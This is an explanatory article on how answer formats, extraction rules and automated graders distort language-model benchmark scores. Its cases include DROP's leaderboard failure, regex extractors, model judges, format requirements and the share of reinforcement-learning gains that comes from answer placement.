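F1 gives the correct sentence the same score as a wrong name. The containment rule accepts the correct sentence but also accepts the one that names Babbage. It can also reject a correct answer because of word order. *Evaluating Open-QA Evaluation* (2023) gives the example of a game released on "8 September 2010". String matching rejects a reply with "September 8, 2010".

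### How DROP failed on a public leaderboard

In 2023, small faults in a scoring program made the DROP results on Hugging Face's *Open LLM Leaderboard* almost meaningless. The leaderboard, a widely used ranking of open models on several benchmarks, had added DROP only three weeks earlier. The great majority of models scored below 10 out of 100 on F1, including some that did well on all the other benchmarks.

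A correct answer of 10 could score zero like this:

1. The prompt contained solved examples. The model answered "10" and then continued the pattern, leaving a blank line and writing "Passage:" followed by an invented sentence about a census.
2. The program stopped the model only at the first full stop, so the invented sentence became part of the reply.
3. The program split the reply into words at spaces but not at line breaks, which left "10" and "Passage" joined as one item.
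4. It then converted numbers to a standard form. The key became "10.0", but the program didn't recognise the joined item as a number, so the model's "10" stayed as it was.
5. A later step separated "10" from "passage". The program compared "10" with "10.0" and found no match.

Fixing the number conversion alone wouldn't have helped much. The processed reply in Hugging Face's example contains seven distinct words, so even if 10 had matched, the standard formula would give an F1 of only 0.25.

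Stopping at the first full stop also cut decimals short. A model about to write 12.25 got no further than 12, and none of the five models that Hugging Face examined closely with the evaluation company Zeno got a decimal answer right. The extra text lowered the scores of some strong models in particular, because they imitated the examples well and so went on to write another.

Hugging Face noticed the problem because DROP scores didn't rise with the models' average on four other benchmarks, as they should have if all five measured related abilities. When it cut the saved replies at the first line break and rescored them, the DROP results agreed well with the other benchmarks. But this couldn't restore the missing decimals, and a proper correction would have meant rerunning more than half the questions. The faulty code closely followed DROP's official scoring program, so Hugging Face removed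 the test until someone wrote a new version.

### Correct answers that string matching rejects

Even a program without such faults can reject correct answers because of their wording. Kamalloo, Dziri and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models*, measured how often this happens. They collected answers from 12 systems to 301 questions taken from real Google searches. Two of the researchers judged each answer without knowing which system had written it, and a third person settled disagreements.

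The table shows percentage scores for four of the systems. InstructGPT answered from memory, while EMDR² and DPR searched Wikipedia and had been trained to give short answers.

| System | Exact match | Token F1 | Human judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT, no examples | 12.6 | 27.5 | 71.4 |
| InstructGPT, 64 examples | 33.9 | 50.5 | 75.8 |
| EMDR² | 53.2 | 62.6 | 73.1 |
| DPR | 45.9 | 52.3 | 58.8 |

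InstructGPT without examples ranked last of the 12 systems by exact match but tied for fourth by human judgment, which ranked the version with examples first. The examples raised InstructGPT's score by 21.3 points under exact match but by only 4.4 under human judgment. Most of the apparent gain came from shorter answers that were more likely to match the key.

Accepting any reply that contains a listed answer would fix only some of the errors exact match makes. Kamalloo and colleagues sorted 493 answers that exact match had rejected and people had accepted. In 10.1% of them, the listed answer appeared inside a longer explanation, such as "Michael Jordan returned to the NBA in 1995" for "1995". Others used a different name or level of detail, or gave a valid answer that wasn't listed. About 14% involved an ambiguous question or an incorrect listed answer.

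Using a language model to judge the answers helped with many of these cases but introduced a new error. As the judge, InstructGPT rated the answers it had written without examples in the prompt above those it had written with examples, the reverse of the human ranking. The answers written without examples were often long, and the judge accepted many that contained invented details.

### How current factual tests grade answers

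Newer tests of factual memory usually have a language model judge whether the reply matches the answer key in meaning. One example is the memory test in *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025). Its answers all appear in Wikipedia, which the tested models probably saw in training, and its questions avoid facts that change over time.

Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleQA Verified*, publish their grading instructions in full. Their test has 1,000 short questions, drawn from an earlier OpenAI set after removing duplicates and correcting or dropping faulty answers. The grader receives the question, the key and the reply, and chooses between "correct", "incorrect" and "not attempted". The main rules are:

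- Extra information doesn't matter unless it contradicts the key. "It was Ada Lovelace, in 1843" would therefore normally count as correct.
- A reply may express doubt or mention several possibilities, as long as it settles on one. A list of guesses without a choice counts as not attempted.
- Numerical keys state an accepted range where an approximate answer is reasonable. For the number of UN Volunteers in 2019, the key is 8,282 and anything from 8,199 to 8,365 is correct.

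The test reports an F1 score, which is the harmonic mean of the share of all questions answered correctly and the share of attempted questions answered correctly. Token F1 applies the same formula to precision and recall, but this score does not measure shared words.

A model's accuracy on the questions it attempts can differ greatly from its accuracy on all questions. In the 2025 results, Claude Opus 4 attempted 35.5% of the questions and got 54.1% of those right, so it answered 19.2% of all questions correctly. Gemini 2.5 Pro attempted nearly every question and got 55.3% of all questions right. The two models were about equally accurate when they answered, although they may not have attempted equally hard questions. Reporting the attempt rate separately lets a reader distinguish a model that declines to answer from one that answers wrongly.

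Models also have to take this test without a search tool, because otherwise it measures searching instead of memory. Haas and colleagues found that scores became nearly perfect when models could search.

### The same fact in six forms

Better grading doesn't help if a model can recall a fact in one form of question but not in another. In *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026) followed 230 simple facts, such as capitals and company headquarters, through the training of Olmo 3 7B. They tested 105 saved versions of the model with six forms of question and ten wordings of each.

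A fact counted as available in a form if the model gave a high average probability to the first token of the right answer. To allow for guessing, the threshold rose from 60% for free answers to 70% for four options and 80% for true-or-false statements. A form counted as working once at least a quarter of the facts were available in it.

The researchers reasoned that if every form drew on the same stored fact, a fact available in one form should also be available in any other form that works. They called this co-emergence. The last column shows how often it happened on time.

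| Form | Example | When the form started to work | Co-emergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completion | The capital city of France is | 70,000 steps | 31.9% |
| Missing word | The capital city of France is ___. | 70,000 steps | 47.4% |
| Open question | What is the capital city of France? | 85,000 steps | 49.7% |
| Multiple choice | The same question with four options | 99,000 steps | 72.3% |
| Negated multiple choice | What is NOT the capital city of France? (two options) | 868,000 steps | 41.9% |
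| True or false | The capital city of France is Paris. | Final stage of pretraining, on long texts | 65.3% |

The first four forms started to work at nearly the same time. The model was saved about every 14,000 steps, and completions, open questions and multiple choice started to work only about one saved version apart. The delay for negated and true-or-false questions is much too long for this spacing to explain. An evaluator who used only those two forms would have missed most of what the model was learning.

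Overall, co-emergence failed in 47.9% of the 1,031 cases tested, and in 50.3% of cases for a larger Olmo model with 32 billion parameters. The larger model's figure fell to 33.5% under a stricter threshold, which also left fewer cases to test. A failure means the fact wasn't available by the expected time, so some of these facts may have become available later.

The low rate for completions needs careful interpretation. "The capital city of France is" could continue with "a" or "known for" as well as "Paris", so a model that knows the answer may still give "Paris" a probability below 60%. The rate also excludes every fact that first became available as a completion, which removes many of the easiest cases.

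Co-emergence depended strongly on the form in which a fact first appeared. When the second form was not a true-or-false question, facts that the model could already produce as a free answer were available on time in that second form in 40% to 90% of cases, depending on the pair of forms. The range was 3% to 42% for facts that the model could already pick out or judge in one of the other three forms. Elhelo and colleagues suggest that choosing an answer requires less knowledge than producing one.

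They also found signs of this separation inside other models. For each combination of fact and form, they searched for a small set of components that the model needed. Disabling these components in a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model lowered accuracy on the fact by 29% to 89% in the targeted form, but by no more than 8% in other forms. In a similar experiment with Gemma 2 9B, accuracy fell less when the model reasoned in writing before answering than when it answered directly, apparently because reasoning let it reach the fact by another route.

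If a model answers correctly about a fact in only one question format, whether it counts as knowing the fact depends partly on the format. A model that reliably names Paris as the capital of France without seeing any options must have stored that fact, so its failure on a true-or-false version is more likely a problem with the format. A correct multiple-choice answer is weaker evidence, because the fact that Paris is in France is enough to pick it over Hanoi, Brasília and Sofia.

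Whether a fact counts as known also depends on the purpose of the test. Someone checking whether further training has removed a fact from a model should count it as known if any form brings it out, since Elhelo and colleagues warn that removal aimed at one form may leave the others intact. A fact that appears only in completions is of little use to a developer building a chatbot. Evaluators can serve both purposes by reporting the share of facts available in at least one free-answer form and the share available in every form. They should choose the forms and wordings in advance, since taking the best of several results lets chance raise the score, as it does in OLMES.

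## Reading answers out of generated text

When a model reasons in writing before it answers, the marking program has to find the answer in the reply. Where to look depends on the prompt, and evaluators word prompts differently even for the same test. Epoch AI compared several published prompts for GPQA-Diamond. In one, OpenAI asks for a last line such as "Answer: B". In another, OpenAI asks for the letter but doesn't say where to put it. In a third, EleutherAI only tells the model to think step by step.

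### How an extractor works

Most answer extractors use search patterns, which programmers call regular expressions. The pattern `Answer: [A-Z]`, for example, matches "Answer:", a space and any capital letter. Molfese, Moroni and colleagues (2025), in *Right Answer, Wrong Score*, built a typical extractor for lettered multiple choice. They looked through sample replies and wrote 18 patterns for the commonest ways of giving an answer. The program tries them in roughly this order:

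1. "Answer:" and a letter, with or without brackets
2. A letter at the start of the reply, followed by a full stop or nothing
3. "correct answer is" and a letter
4. "is" and a letter

The program keeps the first match. If no pattern matches, the reply gets no credit. Trying the loosest patterns last makes sense because they also match by accident. For example, the sentence "The symbol for carbon is C." fits the last pattern, whatever option C is.

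Even the first pattern can misread an answer. As printed in the paper, it doesn't check what follows the letter, so it also matches the first letter of a word. One question in the study asks on which continent people have found most Venus figurines, with the options A. Europe, B. Africa, C. Asia and D. Australia. The pattern would read "Answer: Africa" as A and mark it correct, because A is Europe, the right answer. It would read "Answer: Europe" as E, which isn't an option. The extraction rate doesn't count misreadings like these, only the answers that the extractor misses.

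Some replies contain several answers. In another of the paper's examples, a model goes through four statements about a polynomial and calls each one correct, though only statement A is true. A program would mark this reply right if it kept the first match and wrong if it kept the last. The human readers in the study treated such replies as having no valid answer. Keeping the last match is usually safer for models that reason before answering, since they often consider an option and then reject it.

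Mathematical answers need a further step, because people and models can write the same number in many ways. Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026), in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, describe a strict procedure for MATH-500, a set of competition problems:

1. Find the last complete `\boxed{}` in the reply, pairing up the braces so that a fraction inside the box doesn't end it early.
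2. Strip out dollar signs, percent signs, degree signs, units and spacing commands.
3. Accept what is left only if it is a whole number, a decimal or a simple fraction.
4. Reduce it to lowest terms and check that it equals the key exactly.

Under these rules, 1.5, 3/2 and 6/4 are the same answer, but the mixed number 1½ counts as no answer. The procedure works only for problems whose answer is a single rational number, which left 398 of the 500. Other checkers use computer algebra to test whether two expressions are equal, so (x + 1)² matches x² + 2x + 1.

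### One reply under two rules

Kurt's *Say What You Mean* includes recorded replies that show how much the choice of extraction rule can matter. In the Last Letter test, the model joins the last letters of four names, so the answer for Ian, Peter, Bernard and Stephen is NRDN. The model is instructed to end its reply with "The final answer is" and the four letters.

A strict rule requires "answer is", a space and four letters in a row. It finds no match in the reply "The answer is AAA R." because of the gap between the letters, so the reply counts as wrong. It also rejects "The final answer is: YOOI" because of the colon. A lenient rule allows a colon or quotation mark before the answer and spaces between the letters. It matches "AAA R", and the program can then remove the space and compare AAAR with the key.

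The same recorded replies from Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 35% under the strict rule, 61% under a set of lenient patterns, and 57% when another language model, Claude 3 Haiku, read the answers. Kurt wrote the lenient patterns after looking at these replies, so they probably wouldn't do as well on new ones. The higher score is still probably closer to the truth, because a program will rarely pull the right four letters out of a reply that doesn't contain them.

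That argument doesn't hold for tests with short or common answers. *The Format Tax* gives an example in which a rule-based scorer accepted a reply that mentioned −2, the correct answer, but gave 1 as its final answer. Leniency also doesn't prevent every misreading. Both of the Last Letter rules would extract "ther" as the answer from "The answer is therefore NRDN".

### Comparing extractors with human readers

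Molfese and colleagues measured how accurately different methods extract a model's answer from its reply. They tested eight models, with 1 billion to 8 billion parameters, on the 5,700 questions of MMLU-Redux, a corrected subset of MMLU, using four kinds of prompt. Four people then read 1,000 of the replies and labeled each with the letter of its answer or as having no valid answer. The table shows each method's agreement with these readers as Cohen's kappa, where 100 is perfect agreement.

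| Method | Question only | Think step by step | Required answer form | Five examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search patterns | 90.7 | 84.3 | 97.9 | 97.3 |
| Probability of each letter | 74.7 | – | 94.1 | 90.4 |
| xFinder, 8 billion parameters | 95.8 | 89.7 | 98.4 | 97.3 |
| xFinder, 500 million parameters | 94.8 | 90.3 | 98.4 | 97.3 |
| Another human reader | 98.2 | 97.0 | 98.7 | 100.0 |

xFinder is a language model with extra training in picking the answer out of a reply. It did better than search patterns when the prompt left the form open, but every automatic method got worse when the models reasoned step by step. Human readers hardly did.

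Requiring a format such as "Answer: B" makes answers easy to extract but may make models less accurate. When xFinder extracted the answers, average accuracy was 1.7 points higher without a required format, and 2.5 points higher on science and mathematics questions. Search patterns miss more answers in these free-form replies, so Molfese and colleagues conclude that scoring with search patterns often underestimates models' performance.

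xFinder has faults of its own. It rarely notices that a reply contradicts itself. To test this, the researchers had Gemini 1.5 Flash produce 1,000 replies whose reasoning supported one option and whose last line gave another. The larger xFinder flagged 1.9% of them as invalid and the smaller one 0.6%. On 1,000 replies that argued for several options, the figures were 10.9% and 0.9%. These are artificial replies, so they don't show how often the problem occurs in practice.

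A more serious fault is that the extractor may answer the question itself. xFinder receives the question and options as well as the reply. When the researchers gave it replies that didn't settle on any answer, the larger version still returned a letter for 15% to 59% of the MMLU-Redux questions, depending on the wording. Between 68% and 75% of those letters were correct, far above the 25% expected from guessing. The smaller version returned a letter even more often with one wording, but was correct only about as often as guessing would be. A model that writes vague replies could therefore get credit for correct answers that a capable extractor supplied.

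### How much prompt sensitivity comes from scoring

Many studies have found that small changes in a prompt can change a model's score a lot. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, asked whether the models or the scoring methods were responsible. They ran seven instruction-tuned models on six tests, with 12 prompt wordings for each test. They scored the replies with a traditional method where one existed, and also with a language model that compared each reply with the correct answer.

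On ARC-Challenge, Gemma-2-9B's score ranged from 25% to 90% across the 12 prompts under the traditional method, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the model as judge, the standard deviation was half a point. Model rankings also became more stable. The table shows the average rank correlation between pairs of prompts, where 1 means the models ranked in the same order under both prompts. The first three rows cover the same four open models, and the last covers all seven.

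| Test | Traditional scoring | Model judge |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| OpenBookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| MATH (competition problems) | 0.96 | 0.96 |

The traditional method for the three multiple-choice tests was log-likelihood scoring, so there was no generated text to extract answers from. Switching to a judge changed how the models answered as well as how Hua and colleagues marked them. The large improvements in those rows are therefore evidence against log-likelihood scoring of instruction-tuned models, not against answer extractors. MATH is a better test of extraction because its traditional method was a program that used computer algebra to compare expressions. That program's rankings were as stable as the judge's.

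Prompt wording still affected individual answers. For each test, people marked one model's replies to 50 questions under all 12 prompts. The model was consistently right or consistently wrong on 86% of the ARC-Challenge questions, but on only 52% of the GPQA-Diamond questions. The models weren't sampling at random, so the wording must have changed the outcome on the other 48%. Those changes mostly cancelled out in the average. Hua and colleagues' conclusion that prompt sensitivity is largely an artifact therefore seems right for average scores, but not for individual questions.

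### Recent models that leave out the box

Strict scoring still fails badly with some current models. In a November 2026 study, Ariel and colleagues asked models for a final answer inside `\boxed{}`, either without working or after reasoning step by step. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, an open model with 125 billion parameters, usually left out the box when the prompt told it not to show working. On GSM8K, 81% of these replies were a bare answer, typically three tokens long. The strict rule gave them no credit, while a lenient rule, which the paper calls content scoring, extracted the answer wherever it appeared.

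| Test | No working, strict | No working, lenient | With reasoning, strict | With reasoning, lenient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 11.4 | 40.2 | 96.8 | 97.0 |
| MATH-500 | 11.5 | 46.3 | 93.2 | 93.3 |
| HotpotQA (facts from several passages) | 18.8 | 61.3 | 61.6 | 64.2 |
| BIG-Bench Hard (logic and language) | 50.0 | 65.1 | 91.4 | 92.8 |

When the model reasoned first, it almost always put its answer in the box, so strict scoring exaggerated the benefit of reasoning. On GSM8K, the gain from reasoning was 85 points under strict scoring and 57 under lenient scoring. On HotpotQA, it was 43 points under strict scoring and 3 under lenient scoring.

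Ariel and colleagues found that giving their main panel of smaller models five solved examples raised the average BIG-Bench Hard score by 21.7 points under strict scoring but by only 1.4 under lenient scoring. The share of replies in the required form rose from 56% to 99%, so the examples had mostly taught the models where to put the answer.

Lenient rules can accept wrong answers, so three of the researchers checked a sample of replies by hand without seeing how either rule had marked them. Of 215 replies that the strict rule rejected and the lenient rule accepted, they judged 98.1% to be correct.

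The missing box explains only part of Qwen's low score when it answers without showing its working. When the researchers started the reply with the opening of the box and let the model continue, it scored 51.2% on GSM8K, 11 points above the lenient score for its own direct answers. The answer format can apparently change the answer itself.

### Does asking for a format make models worse?

The debate over this question began when Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024) reported in *Let Me Speak Freely?* that models reasoned significantly worse when they had to answer in a format such as JSON or XML. Kurt's article is a reply to that paper. Kurt works at .txt, which develops software for structured output, and so has a stake in the answer, but readers can check some of the objections in the article.

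The main one concerns the prompts. On Last Letter, Llama-3-8B had scored about 70% in ordinary language and less than 10% in JSON. But the JSON prompt told the model only to "use the tool", without naming a tool, mentioning JSON or listing the fields to fill in. Kurt wrote a prompt that described the format and included an example. The model then scored 77% with the format enforced, compared with 73% without enforcement. With 150 questions, the difference is about six answers, which is too few to show that structure helps, but the 77% does show that the earlier score below 10% came from a bad prompt. *Structured outputs can hurt the performance of LLMs* (2024), a blog post, calls Kurt's reply compelling but keeps to the view in its title.

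*The Format Tax*, from April 2026, is a better test because it separates two possible causes. An instruction to use a format may distract the model or change how it reasons. Enforcing the format with software, called constrained decoding, may also push the model away from what it would have written. The researchers compared free-form answers with answers in a requested format (JSON, XML, Markdown or LaTeX), which they collected with and without enforcement. They used questions from MATH-500, GPQA-Diamond and ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, and scored the answers leniently.

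The format instruction lowered the six open models' scores by about 4 points on average, and enforcement lowered them by less than 2 more. Of the 72 combinations of model, test and format, 39 showed a statistically significant effect, and in 36 of those the effect was already present with the instruction alone. Better enforcement software could therefore recover only a small part of the loss.

The table shows the average change in points for each model across tests, formats and prompts.

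| Model | Free accuracy (%) | Format requested | Format requested and enforced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 67.1 | −5.8 | −8.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.5 | −6.6 | −8.7 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 72.7 | −0.9 | −2.3 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 67.7 | −3.5 | −6.7 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 42.9 | −3.4 | −4.8 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 56.2 | −4.9 | −4.3 |
| GPT-5 nano | 61.9 | −5.2 | −8.0 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 70.8 | +2.5 | −15.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 78.6 | +1.2 | +1.6 (JSON only) |
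| Grok 4.1 Fast | 72.9 | +2.5 | +4.3 (JSON only) |

The three newest closed models did no worse when asked to use a particular format. GPT-5.4 nano did badly only when software enforced a format other than JSON. On MATH-500 with enforced XML, it lost 59 points because it often wrote a placeholder in the answer field instead of doing the calculation. The paper suggests that the model's training in structured output had focused on JSON.

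Requiring a format sometimes raised scores. On ZebraLogic, GPT-5.4 nano and Grok 4.1 Fast scored higher on average with every format when nothing enforced it, apparently because a template with a field for reasoning made them work through the clues more carefully. OLMo 3.1 32B also gained on these puzzles, but the reason was that 16% of its replies were guesses with no reasoning when it answered freely.

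Even this study nearly overstated how much formatting lowers accuracy, because of its answer extractor. The first scoring program for MATH-500 couldn't handle some answers inside format markup. It rejected "10%" when the key was 10, and "x = 3, x = 5, x = 7" when the key was "3,5,7". GPT-5.4 nano then graded the same replies and accepted some that the program had rejected or failed to read. These made up 3.3% of all free-form replies but 10.5% of all Markdown replies. Using the model's grades reduced the estimated average accuracy drop on MATH-500 from 10.1 points to 6.6, so about a third of the original estimate was a scoring error.

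The cause of the rest of the loss is less clear. About 71% of the formatted replies were shorter than the free reply to the same question, and correct answers most often became wrong where the length changed most. This is consistent with the idea that a format request makes a model shorten its reasoning. But each model answered each question only once per condition, with random sampling, so some answers would also have changed between two free replies.

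### Answering first and formatting afterwards

If the loss comes from reasoning and formatting at the same time, a model should do better when it handles them one after the other. *The Format Tax* tested this with two separate requests. The first asked the question without mentioning a format, and the second asked the model to put its answer into the required form. Accuracy was significantly higher than when the model did both at once in 42 of 72 combinations, by 6.8 points on average, and significantly lower in 2. Letting the model reason in a hidden scratchpad before a single formatted reply improved accuracy in 43 combinations but reduced it in 11.

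Using one request for reasoning and another for formatting the answer takes longer and uses roughly twice as many tokens. *Thinking Before Constraining* (2026) proposes combining them in a single request. The model reasons freely until it writes a trigger token, and only then does the software enforce the format.

Models sometimes scored higher with two requests than when answering freely. On GPQA-Diamond, Qwen3-8B gained 7 points and OLMo 3.1 32B gained 8. Changing the format of a wrong answer can't make it right, so the second request probably recovered some answers that the scorer couldn't read in the free reply, or gave the model another chance to solve the problem. An evaluator who uses this method should therefore check how often the answer changes between the two replies.

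The remedy was also incomplete for writing tasks. A model judge rated Qwen3-32B's work 6.8 points lower when it wrote directly in LaTeX than when it wrote freely. Writing freely and then reformatting reduced the loss to 0.5 points, but other models still lost several points this way.

### Having a model compare the answers

If a language model does the marking, the evaluated model doesn't have to follow any answer format. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) recommend this even for questions that were originally multiple choice. The evaluated model sees the question without its options and answers freely. A second model decides whether the reply matches the reference answer, as in the factual tests described earlier.

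Graders mark answers much more accurately when they have a reference answer. Chandak and colleagues compared several ways of marking Qwen2.5-7B's answers to the hardest MATH problems. They measured each method's agreement with a rule-based mathematics checker, on a scale similar to kappa where 1 is perfect. DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion parameters, reached 0.72 without a reference and 0.98 with one. A grader with only 1.7 billion parameters reached 0.97 with a reference. A multiple-choice version of the same problems reached 0.26, mostly because the model picked the right option for problems it couldn't solve without seeing the options.

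Many questions in other subjects have no rule-based checker, so Chandak and colleagues also graded replies to MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond by hand. Grades from recent models agreed with the human grades about as well as the human grades agreed with each other. Some models changed rank when answer matching replaced multiple choice. The researchers report that a benchmark costs no more to run with answer matching than with multiple choice.

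Answer matching doesn't suit every question. "Which of the following is a noble gas?" has several correct answers without its options, so evaluators have to rewrite or drop such questions, and the remaining set may be easier or harder than the original. For some tasks, checking an answer directly is simpler than comparing it with a reference. For example, if the task is to give a network that contains a loop, a program can look for the loop.

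Hua and colleagues' results offer some reassurance against the common objection that the grader has biases of its own, such as favouring its own replies. When GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash each graded seven models on ARC-Challenge, their average scores for each model differed by less than a point. Gemini scored 95.1% when it graded itself and 95.9% when GPT-4o-mini graded it. However, ARC answers are short and easy to compare, so this is weak evidence about grading long or technical replies.

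A grader with good average agreement can still make a comparison between models unfair. If it is wrong on 2% of all replies, it does little harm when the errors affect every model equally, but if they all favour one model out of ten, that model could gain 20 percentage points. This might happen when one model's replies are vaguer than the others', because the grader is then more able to fill in answers from its own knowledge, as xFinder tended to do. Having people check a sample of each model's replies would reveal such a bias, especially if the sample concentrates on cases where two scoring methods disagree, as Ariel and colleagues' sample did.

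### Format failures in agent tests

In an agent test, the model has to produce output that software can read many times during a single task. It works through a program called a scaffold, which gives it tools such as a file editor or a database search. To use a tool, the model writes a request with a fixed structure, often in JSON. If the scaffold can't read the request, the tool doesn't run, and the model may use up steps retrying. The finished work is also checked in a particular place, so an agent that correctly describes a software fix in its last message can still fail because it never saved the change to the file.

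The interface that carries messages, tool requests and results between a model and the scaffold can have a large effect on the model's score. Epoch AI cites a case from tau-bench, in which a model uses tools to help a customer played by a second model. The Chinese developer MiniMax reported that its model scored 23 points higher through the company's own interface than through Chat Completions, a standard interface that most providers support. An evaluator using Chat Completions could therefore have greatly underestimated the model. It is unclear how much of the gap came from failed tool requests, because other differences may have contributed, such as whether the interface passed the model's earlier reasoning back to it.

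OpenAI has reported a smaller effect, with scores on the programming test SWE-bench Verified improving by up to 3% when evaluators use its newer Responses interface. Changing the whole scaffold made a difference of up to 11% for GPT-5 and 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking on the same test, but scaffolds also differ in their tools and instructions, so format is only one possible reason. Epoch AI also found that some companies hosting open models returned empty or cut-off replies before reaching the length limit. Counting these replies as failures lowers the model's score because of a fault in the service.

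## How much of a reinforcement learning gain is answer format

A scoring program that reads only boxed answers distorts a comparison when one model uses the box more than the other, and training can create this difference. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a model on problems whose answers a program can check, mostly in mathematics and programming. Developers usually report its effect as the trained model's score minus the base model's, so any change in where the model puts its answers becomes part of the reported improvement.

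### Why the reward teaches the answer's place

GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a common training method for RLVR, repeats these steps:

1. The model writes several replies to one problem, for example eight.
2. A program looks for the final answer in each reply. It gives a reward of 1 if it finds the correct answer and 0 otherwise.
3. The training software subtracts the group's average reward from each reply's reward and divides by the standard deviation. The result is the reply's advantage.
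4. It then adjusts the model to make replies with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely.

The grading program can't reward a correct answer it doesn't find. Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning*, gave a reward only if the answer was correct and inside a box or an answer tag. Suppose a model writes two correct answers in a box, three correct answers in plain text and three wrong answers. The average reward is 0.25, so the two boxed answers get a normalized advantage of about +1.7 and the other six get about −0.6. The update therefore discourages the three correct but unboxed answers as strongly as the wrong ones.

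Models probably learn the box format quickly because it is the same for every problem, while the mathematics changes. In one of Du and colleagues' examples, a word problem about DVDs, the base model works out the correct answer, 7, but leaves out the tag. The trained model does essentially the same arithmetic and adds the tag.

A higher score after training can therefore mean quite different things:

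| What changed | How to recognise it |
|---|---|
| The answer moved | A scorer that accepts answers in any clear form finds little or no improvement. |
| An existing ability became reliable | That scorer finds an improvement, but the base model can already solve the same problems with a solved example in the prompt, or in some of many attempts. |
| A new ability appeared | The trained model solves problems that the base model fails however often it tries and however the evaluator words the prompt. |

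### Two extractors on the same outputs

Lyu measured how much of the improvement comes from moved answers by scoring the same outputs twice. One score comes from an extractor copied from public evaluation or training code. The other comes from a fixed extractor that Lyu wrote, which reads a stated answer in the box or in the text. The two gains are:

reported gain = trained model's accuracy − base model's accuracy, both read by the public extractor

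fixed gain = trained model's accuracy − base model's accuracy, both read by the fixed extractor

Lyu calls the difference between these two the format gain. Dividing it by the reported gain gives the format share:

format gain = reported gain − fixed gain

format share = format gain ÷ reported gain

On 500 ARC-Challenge questions, training raised Qwen2.5-7B's score by 30.6 points with an extractor that reads only the box, and by 9.8 points with the fixed extractor. The format gain is therefore 20.8 points, or 68% of the 30.6-point gain.

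Lyu repeated this with other models, tests, prompts and extractors. The main result covers four base models of about 7 billion parameters and their trained successors, tested on MMLU, MMLU-Pro and ARC-Challenge. The training rewarded only mathematics, so developers would normally take a gain on these tests as a sign that the model had learned something more general.

Across 46 comparisons, the average gain was 22.5 points with the public extractors and 4.0 points with the fixed extractor. The format share was 82%, with a 95% interval from 77% to 87%. Lyu added up the gains before dividing, because a comparison with a gain close to zero under the public extractors could otherwise produce a very large percentage and dominate the average.

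The difference comes from how often the models boxed their answers. Among replies with an answer that the fixed extractor could read, 26.6% from the base models contained a box, compared with 58.3% from the trained models. Nearly all the other base-model answers followed a phrase such as "the answer is". Replies that were cut off before reaching a box don't explain the gap, which was even wider on questions where neither model reached the length limit.

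On free-form mathematics, both the base models and the trained models put 96% to 97% of their readable answers in a box. Extractors that read only the box measured almost no format gain there.

### How far the 82% can be trusted

Lyu chose the prompts, wrote the fixed extractor and decided which comparisons to pool. The prompt made a moderate difference to the format share, which was 79% when the prompt asked for a box and 86% when it didn't. In an earlier pilot that placed the request for a box differently, the share for one pair on MMLU was only 31%, compared with 88% and 86% under the two main prompts. The base model gave no readable answer in 45% of its replies in the pilot. Much of the improvement there came from giving an answer at all, which the fixed extractor counts as a real gain.

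Lyu pooled only comparisons where the public extractor reported a clearly positive gain. This probably raises the share a little, because it selects cases where that extractor happened to favour the trained model. Including every comparison that the fixed extractor could read lowers the share to 79%. Excluding only those with a reported gain of exactly zero gives 75%.

To check the fixed extractor, Lyu had Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 read 2,720 replies without the answer key or the names of the models that wrote them. Claude Opus 5.5 settled the few disagreements. The format share based on these readings was 77%, with an interval from 70% to 85%.

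Before running this check, Lyu set a rule for deciding whether the readers agreed with the extractor, and by that rule the result was inconclusive. The sample was too small to show whether 77% and 82% really differ. Both figures are well above half, though no person has checked the replies.

The choice of public extractor matters more. These are the gains that different extractors report on the same ARC-Challenge outputs:

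| Extractor | What it reads | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| MATH evaluation code and Open-Reasoner-Zero | The last box | +30.6 |
| Lyu's fixed extractor | The box or a stated answer in the text | +9.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math | The box, then letters in the text | +1.0 |
| simple-evals | A line such as "Answer: B" | −1.8 |

The Qwen2.5-Math extractor found base-model answers that Lyu's missed, such as a whole option written on its own line. On a sample of 80 of these questions, the model readers scored both models at 90% accuracy. The true gain in this example may therefore be close to zero, which would make the 68% format share too low.

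But an evaluator who had used Qwen2.5-Math's extractor from the start would have reported hardly any gain, and so would have had almost no format gain to remove. Across all its comparisons in the main result, that extractor had a format share of 56%, compared with 85% and 83% for the two extractors that read only the box. Those two contributed 89% of the total reported gain, so the 82% mainly describes what happens when an evaluator applies a box-only extractor to multiple-choice questions. Lyu chose that pairing, and the extractors' own developers don't use it on these tests.

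The range of models is also narrow. All four pairs come from SimpleRL, a family of open releases by one research group. The three Qwen pairs account for 98.5% of the reported gain, and two of those share a base model.

Lyu also tested a larger model, Qwen2.5-32B, and a version of it trained with DAPO, another reinforcement learning method, and found a much lower format share of 2.1% (95% interval −18.5% to 19.9%). Lyu had decided in advance that a share below 40% would limit the main finding to models with 7 billion parameters or fewer.

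When the prompt asked for a box, the 32B base model used one in 99.2% of its replies, so training could do little to improve answer placement. Under this prompt, the average gain was 6.4 points with the public extractors and 5.8 with the fixed extractor, which is evidence of an improvement on these tests unrelated to the box.

The results are less clear when the prompt doesn't ask for a boxed answer. The trained model boxed only 14.8% of its answers, so the gain measured by the box-only extractor depends on those few replies. The fixed extractor read most of the replies and measured a similar gain, but the agreement is partly a coincidence. It is also impossible to tell from one pair of models whether the low share of boxed answers was due to the model's size, the training method or the base model.

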